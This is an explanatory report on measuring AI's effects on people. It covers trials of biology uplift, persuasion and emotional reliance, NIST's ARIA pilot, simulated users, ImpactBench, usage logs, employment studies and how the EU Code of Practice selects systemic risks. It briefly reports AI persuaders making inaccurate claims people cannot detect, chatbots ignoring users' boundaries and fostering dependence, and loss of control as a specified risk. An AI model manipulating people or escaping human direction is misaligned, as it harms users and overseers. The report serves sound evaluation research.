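| True success rate with AI | Increase over 6.6% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 times | about 1,090 |
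| 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | about 100 |
| 22% | 3.3 times | about 77 |

If the models had doubled a beginner's chance of completing the sequence, the trial would probably have missed it. A doubling would matter a great deal to a biosecurity official, so the null result does not show that the models were safe.

The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed, but Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by their own method. They calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They tested only for improvement, which makes the test somewhat more sensitive and lowers the formula's 22% to about 20%. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the trial would have been big enough if the tasks had been that easy.

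The trial is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the models had raised the completion rate to 40%, about 31 of the 77 people would have finished, but four did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using the models, which newer ones have since replaced.

A future trial could detect a smaller relative increase with the same number of people by measuring a more common outcome than completing the whole sequence, which hardly anyone does. For the cell-growing task, where the base rate was 55%, groups of 76 could detect a rise to about 76%, a relative increase of less than 40%. The drawback is that growing cells is much further from making a virus than completing the whole sequence is, so success at it may not lead to the harm.

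### Persuasion: people move further than expected

The biology benchmarks made models look more useful to beginners than they proved to be. Persuasion is a different case, because older AI systems had been no more persuasive than people on average, and one built for debating could not match professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models against people who were good at persuading and had strong reasons to try. Researchers from Oxford, two other universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four registered experiments, which measured persuasion on 6,923 people.

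In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated the position again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

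| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved a little, though not by a statistically significant amount, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

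The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It had been writing replies of 294 words on average with almost no delay, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it can deliver. However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, and the evidence about factual claims is a correlation.

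A model's persuasiveness is hard to measure by testing the model alone. A benchmark of factual accuracy would not have revealed it, because inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could also barely tell when a partner was making things up. Downstream providers can change the length and speed of replies, so two products built on the same model could differ a good deal in how persuasive they are.

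In the fourth experiment, the team gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but nobody knows if the result would hold for a vote or a large donation, and persuading people to give away their savings would be hard to justify as research.

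The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their positions once more, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. A study that ended with the conversation would have given a very misleading idea of how far people's opinions had changed. On the other hand, most people who use chatbots use them repeatedly, and no one has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up. (A shift of two points may also matter across an electorate, but this kind of experiment cannot measure effects on a whole population.)

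The setting favoured the AI in some respects. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of them. Outsiders also can't check most of the conversations, because the AI Security Institute withholds transcripts that contain personal data and could help others train more persuasive models.

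### Emotional reliance over four weeks

Some effects appear only over multiple conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from OpenAI, the model's provider. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

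The finding that attracts most concern is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and saw less of other people. The analysis adjusts for their earlier scores on the same questionnaires. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot rather than being randomly assigned an amount of time. They averaged about five minutes a day, with a range from 1 to nearly 28. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked to the chatbot more for that reason, and the data fit that explanation as well as they fit the chatbot causing the harm.

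The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

The comparison between formats is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though the advantage shrank or vanished among heavy users. But the format affected how much time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares voice users with text users who chose to talk for equally long, and those may be different sorts of people.

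In an automated analysis of the conversations, the text chatbot looked the best of the three. On average, 47% of its messages to a participant were empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. It reminded people more often of the value of human company, and it ignored their boundaries in about 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the expressive voice. Yet for a given amount of use, its users were the most dependent, which someone judging the chatbots by their transcripts would have missed. Fang and colleagues suggest that the emotional richness of the text conversations may have encouraged people to rely on them.

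Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers order lonely people to spend hours a day with a chatbot. It would be more acceptable to recruit people who already do so and ask a random half to cut down. If that half then became less lonely relative to the rest, the case that heavy use causes harm would be much stronger.

### NIST's ARIA programme

These four studies each used a design made for one question, so their results are hard to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to build a common procedure through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for each application. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to confirm what the application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary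 purpose, which NIST expects will show what content they encounter and whom that content helps or harms.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, who wrote up the pilot for NIST, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application carried out at least one of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. Discussing television series without giving away the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals that respect allergies represented the risks of personalisation, such as bias. Planning travel tested whether an application confidently states falsehoods. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires about their experience.

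NIST combines all this into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives three examples.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because their tasks differ, but the scores within each row can be compared. Applications A and B looked safer on fixed prompts than with people, and B scored worse in ordinary use than under deliberate attack. C's worst score by far came from the fixed prompts. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, which included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better", so they may have been harder than most users' requests.

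The testers and the annotators also disagreed. The field testers' questionnaire responses produced lower risk scores than the annotators' ratings for the travel planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56), but a higher score for the television application (5.00 against 3.58). A user can be satisfied with a travel plan that contains a mistake, and an annotator can miss what it is like to have a series spoiled. The annotators found even a simple rule difficult to apply. In 111 of 741 judgements made before NIST calibrated the ratings, they could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

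The pilot shows that the procedure works, but it provides little evidence about the risks of AI. The example scores have no margins of error, and NIST lists measuring uncertainty as future work. The pilot also had no comparison group, so this kind of field testing can show that a person got a meal plan with nuts in it, but not whether they would have done better with a cookery website. In that respect, ARIA is closer to a product trial than to an uplift study. To find out what an application causes, NIST would need to add a group that does the same task without it.

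### Can simulated users replace people?

Trials with real users take weeks or months, and a provider may have released a new model before the results are in. The delay affects whether the law can reasonably require these trials, and it makes it appealing to have a language model play the user instead. A simulated user costs very little, doesn't get tired and doesn't need ethics approval.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely such simulations resemble real people. They used a customer service benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and shop orders, and a model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. They then scored resemblance from 0 to 100 by averaging four measures of how the user behaves, one of how often the agent succeeds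 and one of how the user rates the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave complete information at the start, were rarely unsure of anything, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, where a person would have complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent more generously afterwards. GPT-5.1, a recent model, rated its overall quality higher than people did by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

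The agent's success rate is the most relevant of the six measures for predicting results. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and real customers in each. The average gap was about 10 percentage points with the best simulator in their main table and 22 with the worst. Two batches of people differed from each other by 8 points. So a well-chosen simulator can give a fair estimate of how often an agent will complete a routine task. But the simulator with the smallest gap was one of the least human in its style of communication, and an evaluator can't know which simulator to trust without first running the study with people.

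The human customers were online workers following written instructions, so simulated customers could differ even more from people who have actually missed a flight. People also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) ran tasks from the same benchmark with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

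The limits of simulated users are a greater concern for safety evaluations than for customer service evaluations. In the Oxford medical study, conversations failed partly because people left out information the model needed. A test using a simulated patient who describes every symptom in the first message would miss that failure.

### Expert-written tests: ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, is the most ambitious attempt at a cheap test of AI's effects on people. Several of its developers also worked on the four-week chatbot trial. ImpactBench has 809 measures, taken from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Each measure describes something a chatbot should do, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, or should avoid, such as excessive flattery. For each one, a language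 model writes scenarios in teenage and adult versions. A second model plays the user for up to six exchanges, and a third reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Across 48,540 conversations with a simulated user instructed to provoke failures, ten recent models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of cases and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work for them, only 16.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that the simulated user applied strong or extreme pressure in 71% of them. The percentages therefore show how models behave under pressure, which helps developers find weaknesses, but they do not estimate how often users come to harm.

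Archiwaranguprok and colleagues made more checks than most benchmark developers do. The majority view of outside experts matched the judging model's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Internal experts found the simulated user at least somewhat realistic in 81% of a sample of conversations. The judging model assessed the same conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. The models that play the user and the judge are both among the ten under test, which is a weakness because either might favour its own way of writing.

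All of these checks concern the conversation. They support the claim that ImpactBench correctly identifies flattery, but its construct validity as a test of "impact on humans" also depends on whether people who get less flattery are better off. The developers accept that evaluation must ultimately connect such behaviour to outcomes in people. In the four-week trial, the chatbot with the most caring transcripts had the most dependent users, which is a reason not to assume that connection. ImpactBench also awards marks for encouraging human relationships, one of the things that chatbot did most.

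A transcript can predict an effect on people, as the persuasion experiments show. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's opinions moved. An evaluator could now count the claims a new model makes and get a reasonable first estimate of its power to change opinions, for a tiny fraction of the cost of another trial. But this is possible only because thousands of people had the conversations first, and the estimate applies only to changes in opinion. In earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

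No study has yet linked ImpactBench scores to outcomes for real users. Researchers could test for a link by giving a few hundred consenting adults different models for a month and checking whether the users of higher-scoring models learn more, or depend less on the chatbot. Teenagers would be harder to study, though they are one of the two groups ImpactBench is meant to cover.

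## How effects on society are measured after release

A trial of a chatbot usually involves a few hundred or a few thousand people, while a popular product has hundreds of millions of users. Some harms are too rare to appear in trials, and others, such as changes in the job market, appear only when a technology is widely used. Evaluators therefore need post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a model's use and effects after release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes requirements for it.

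A simple calculation shows how much a perfect test result can leave open. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 prompts about some dangerous situation and it handles all of them well. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

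p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If 800 million people each encountered the tested situation once, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 2.4 million failures.

The 2.4 million failures are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The tester would need about three million prompts without a failure to lower the bound to 800. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what people would type in that situation. If the tester made them up, the bound applies only to prompts like the tester's.

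### Usage logs

Providers can look for rare failures in their users' conversations, but reading private chats is intrusive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that the assistant could weaken people's control over their own lives. Language models classify each conversation, for example by whether the user treats the assistant as an authority or needs it to get through the day. A tool called Clio then groups similar conversations and summarizes them, with illustrative quotes that are not the users' own words. This lets the researchers see common patterns without reading what anyone wrote.

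The researchers found that the filter that picks out conversations for closer analysis missed just over 10% of those with any moderate or severe warning sign. They also chose some of the signs partly because a single transcript is enough to identify them, so the method is less suited to detecting dependence that builds up over months. Logs contain only what people type, so an analyst can see a user ask whether to leave a partner but usually can't see what the user does next.

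The best-known figures from usage logs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated what percentage of weekly users showed possible signs of three problems. The third column below applies those percentages to 800 million users.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
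| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. The first two rows count people in distress, and some of any 800 million people will be in distress for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT increases distress, researchers would need the rate of distress among similar people who don't use it.

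OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 65% in those about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it published only the reductions, not the failure rates. A 65% cut would leave a failure rate of 3.5% if the starting rate were 10%, but 0.35% if it were 1%.

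OpenAI did publish actual rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, in which the new model followed the guidelines 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 8% therefore can't be applied to the 560,000 people in the table, and the published figures don't allow anyone outside OpenAI to work out how many users get a bad reply. Even that number would not be a count of people harmed, because a reply can break the guidelines without hurting anyone.

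Rare problems are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The measured rate would be about 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

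### Surveys and interviews

Users can describe effects that they never mention to a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines the chats and reflections of people who use AI companions, and records which kinds of emotional overreliance occur with which harms to relationships. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion was part of the most common pairing, which occurred 27 times. When one participant described trouble with a romantic partner, the chatbot repeatedly attributed it to the participant's own emotional patterns and urged them to change, advice that a filter for abusive language would probably miss.

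Close study of this kind can show how a harm comes about and what it is like for the person, but not how common it is. Another participant realised how lonely they had been only after starting to talk to the chatbot, which suggests that the loneliness came first. It was also hard to tell from the four-week trial of emotional reliance whether heavy use was a cause or a symptom.

Representative surveys can estimate how common something is, and they are more useful when researchers can link the answers to official records. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish project that linked workers' answers about chatbots to administrative data on their pay. In the second wave, nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users differed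 in pay, but the gap existed before ChatGPT did. Without the older records, researchers could easily have attributed it to chatbots.

### Incident databases and environmental measurement

Incident databases collect reports of harm that has happened. Weidinger and colleagues mention two, the AI Incident Database and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, as ways to identify risks from generative AI. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible, even if nobody had thought to test for it. An entry can also show a connection between events that separate tests would miss. In the Pentagon case, for example, it could link the fake picture to the fall in share prices.

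Incident counts are poor evidence of how risky AI is, because incident databases don't record the uses that went well. If reports double in a year while use of AI triples, the rate of reported incidents per use falls by a third. Counts can also rise because journalists have become more interested in the subject. Slow and scattered harms may never be reported. A graduate who doesn't get an interview because a firm has automated the job has no incident to report, and probably doesn't know that AI was the reason.

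Environmental effects are easier to trace to their cause, since the operator of a data centre can meter the electricity its computers use. Weidinger and colleagues count the energy a model needs to produce its output among the capability measures, because testers can measure it without users. But total consumption also depends on how much people use the model. If a new model uses half as much energy per reply and people request ten times as many replies, consumption rises fivefold. Outsiders who know only the energy per reply can't calculate the total without the number of replies, which the provider holds. Whoever calculates the total also has to decide whether to include the energy used to train the model and make the chips, and emissions depend on how the local grid generates its power.

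### Young workers and the attribution problem

Payroll records and official statistics can reveal harms that no individual could report. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

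Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 instead of 110, on an index that started at 100). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms appear to be hiring fewer young people for these jobs, and have not been losing or dismissing more of them. The decline is steepest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude more to do tasks for them than to help them do the tasks themselves.

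Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9% in the sample, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The decline and the growth may be connected. For example, if there would have been 100 young programmers and 100 young electricians, but ten of the programmers train as electricians instead, the numbers become 90 and 110, a gap of 18% although everyone has a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but that measure doesn't count people who choose a less exposed job from the start.

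They also say that they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates are one rival explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that exposed occupations cluster in industries sensitive to borrowing costs, such as finance and information. Job advertisements for these occupations began to fall around March 2022, when the US Federal Reserve started raising rates, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

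Frank and colleagues found the same timing in unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. Their statistical model shows a large effect of AI exposure after the launch, but the effect almost disappears when they account for interest rates. Unemployment claims tend to miss graduates who have never had a job, so the team also analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. However, the profiles include no jobs that started after December 2024, so the team's data can't be used to explain why the gap in the payroll data has kept widening since.

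Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer experienced people. Jobs that can be done from home are largely those that language models can help with, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. When either ranking is used alone, a score two standard deviations higher predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same statistical model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain.

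Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations on the payroll data. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for one factor at a time.

| Adjustment | Relative decline for ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
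| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, and the gap has kept growing since they peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture what happened to office jobs. Remote work also matters much less than Lambert and Schindler found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure, so they attribute the disagreement to the data. One study used payrolls, and the other used online profiles and advertisements. Remote work and AI may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic turned routine office tasks into work a machine could take over.

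Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting it roughly in half. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Whether to adjust for education is disputed. The lower figure is better if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But if language models replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

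The ADP payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two figures are close, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. So the gap is probably real in American office work, but the figure for the whole economy is doubtful.

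Other evidence is mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. In Canada, the monthly hiring rate for young workers fell less in the jobs that AI could most easily replace (from 3.2% to 3.0%) than in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4.0% to 3.3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Some narrower effects look clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online freelancing platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

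AI may well account for some of the gap, especially the part that has opened since interest rates peaked, but nobody has shown how much. More payroll data of the same kind probably won't answer this, because the economy has no comparison group unaffected by AI. A firm that doesn't use AI still competes with firms that do, and may stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later. Frank and colleagues add that November 2022 is a poor dividing line between "before AI" and "after AI", since models were already improving steadily.

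Workers also use many models at once. The Claude usage data cover only one provider, so even if AI were proven to affect employment, researchers could not tell which company's model was responsible. The effects are also slow to appear. The gap took more than three years to reach 19%, and providers replaced their models several times in that period.

The most useful comparison would be between similar firms that adopted AI at different times, but AI providers hold the data on who uses their models, while ADP holds the data on whom each firm employs. ADP gave the Stanford researchers anonymised records, so they can't match a firm's hiring to its use of AI. Their agreement with ADP also prevents them from publishing the records for others to check. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the update, advises readers not to treat any single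 study as definitive.

### What can be estimated before release

The exposure ratings in the employment studies are a kind of forecast, because anyone can produce them from a list of job tasks before any worker has used the model. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes their use in predicting which groups and places AI is most likely to affect, and which of them could adapt. The ratings don't show whether employment will rise or fall. If AI makes software cheaper to write, firms may employ fewer programmers, or they may order so much more software that they need more programmers. Numerical forecasts can also be far off, as they were before the biology trial.

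Evaluators can study comparable technologies for evidence about slow effects that no test of a new model could provide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that employment and wages eventually grew strongly after information technology spread, though some workers gained more than others. But evaluators' conclusions depend on which technology they pick, and they can't calculate a margin of error for an analogy. Such comparisons are more useful for identifying what to monitor, such as entry-level hiring, than for predicting how much it will change.

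A staged rollout gives stronger evidence because it creates a comparison group. The provider gives the new model to a random subset of users while the rest keep the old one for a while. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week, the sample-size formula from the biology trial gives about 34,000 people per group to detect a doubling and about 2.35 million per group to detect a 10% rise. The smaller rise would still mean 56,000 more people a week among 800 million users. A company as large as OpenAI has enough users to run this comparison, but an outside researcher would need its cooperation. These group sizes assume that the provider can identify the signs without error, and false positives would increase them.

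Even a well-run rollout would only compare the new model with the old one, and would not show how chatbots in general affect people. Some of the people waiting for the new model would also try a competitor's. Effects on employment would be even harder to measure. One worker's use of AI can affect a colleague's job, so the provider would have to assign whole firms or regions at random, and it would probably have to keep the groups separate for years.

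## How European rules decide which risks a provider assesses

European Union law requires the provider of a leading AI model to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The law defines systemic risk but doesn't list the risks, so for many social harms the provider decides whether the definition applies. If it decides that a harm falls outside the definition, the law's systemic risk rules don't require it to evaluate that harm.

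### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers. It can harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

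The Act uses computing power as a rough guide to which models have such capabilities. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its guidance that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

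Article 55 requires those companies to evaluate the model, including by red teaming, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article doesn't name particular risks or call for tests with users.

The detail is in the Code, published on 10 July 2025 after nine months of drafting led by independent experts appointed by the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which contains ten commitments, most divided into numbered measures, and appendices that define the risks and set standards for testing. Providers can also show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

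Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies can also sign individual chapters. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced that it would not sign the Code.

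A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but it must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, that its own methods are adequate. The Code's list of required risks doesn't bind it, though in practice it would have trouble justifying an assessment that left out biological weapons.

### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out the procedure for identifying risks and requires every signatory to assess four of them, called the specified systemic risks. The first is that a model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack or accident. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation,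 the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

For all other risks, the provider follows three steps. It first lists the risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. The list has to be based on the five areas of harm in the Act and draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The provider must also take into account published research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel that advises it. If the AI Office published a warning about chatbots and loneliness, for example, every signatory would have to consider it, though none would have to agree.

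The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The Code lists three "essential characteristics", taken from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six other characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as growing with the number of users, materialising quickly or being hard to reverse. Possible sources include the model's capabilities, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances such as its number of users.

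The provider uses this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic risks. The Code has no scoring rule for that decision, and nobody outside the company has to approve it in advance.

Which risks a provider must assess depends heavily on how the word "specific" is read. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models don't pose it. On a looser reading, it is enough that advanced capabilities make the risk considerably worse. The experts who chaired the drafting lean towards the strict reading. In a statement that accompanied the final text, also on the Future of Life Institute page, they urged the Commission to clarify that the obligations cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". But the Code gives some support to the looser reading. One of its contributing characteristics is that a risk grows with capability, and its recitals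 direct signatories to resolve doubts about the list in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm as well as the definition.

Suppose 2% of people who use an old, weak chatbot become dependent on it. If 2% of a new model's users also become dependent, the new model's capabilities have made no difference, and the risk is probably not specific to those capabilities on either reading. If 6% become dependent, the strict reading still excludes the risk because the weak chatbot poses it too, but on the looser reading the provider should keep it because it has tripled.

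The provider would need a trial with users to learn whether the figure is 2% or 6%. But the Code requires evaluations only for risks that the provider has already identified as systemic. When identifying those risks, the provider only has to consider information that exists or that it can gather by lighter means, such as a literature review. It can therefore drop a risk for lack of evidence that the risk is specific to advanced models, even though an evaluation would have supplied that evidence.

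### Two cases: emotional dependence and discriminatory advice

Suppose a provider is about to release a new model that will power its own chatbot and other companies' products. Researchers have raised two concerns. Some users of similar chatbots seem to become emotionally dependent on them, and similar models suggest lower salaries to job applicants whose names mark them as members of a minority. The table shows how both concerns go through Measure 2.1, with the provider making every decision.

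| Decision | Emotional dependence | Discriminatory advice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it go on the list of candidates? | Very likely, since public mental health is one of the Code's examples | Very likely, since non-discrimination is another |
| How broadly should the provider word it? | "Dependence among heavy users" or "harm to mental health" | "Biased salary advice" or "unequal access to work" |
| Is it specific to high-impact capabilities? | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
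| Is the impact on the EU market significant? | Depends on how many people are affected and how badly | Depends on how many people act on the advice and how much they lose |
| Can it spread at scale across the value chain? | Yes, if companion apps use the model | Yes, if recruitment and careers products use it |

The wording matters because a narrowly worded risk is easier to dismiss. A provider might conclude that biased salary advice is too small to have a significant impact on the EU market, then conclude the same about biased advice on loans and on housing. A single candidate risk called "discrimination in advice" would cover all three. Measure 2.1 does not stop a provider from splitting a risk into parts that are each too small to count as significant, although the duty to interpret the Code in good faith counts against doing so deliberately.

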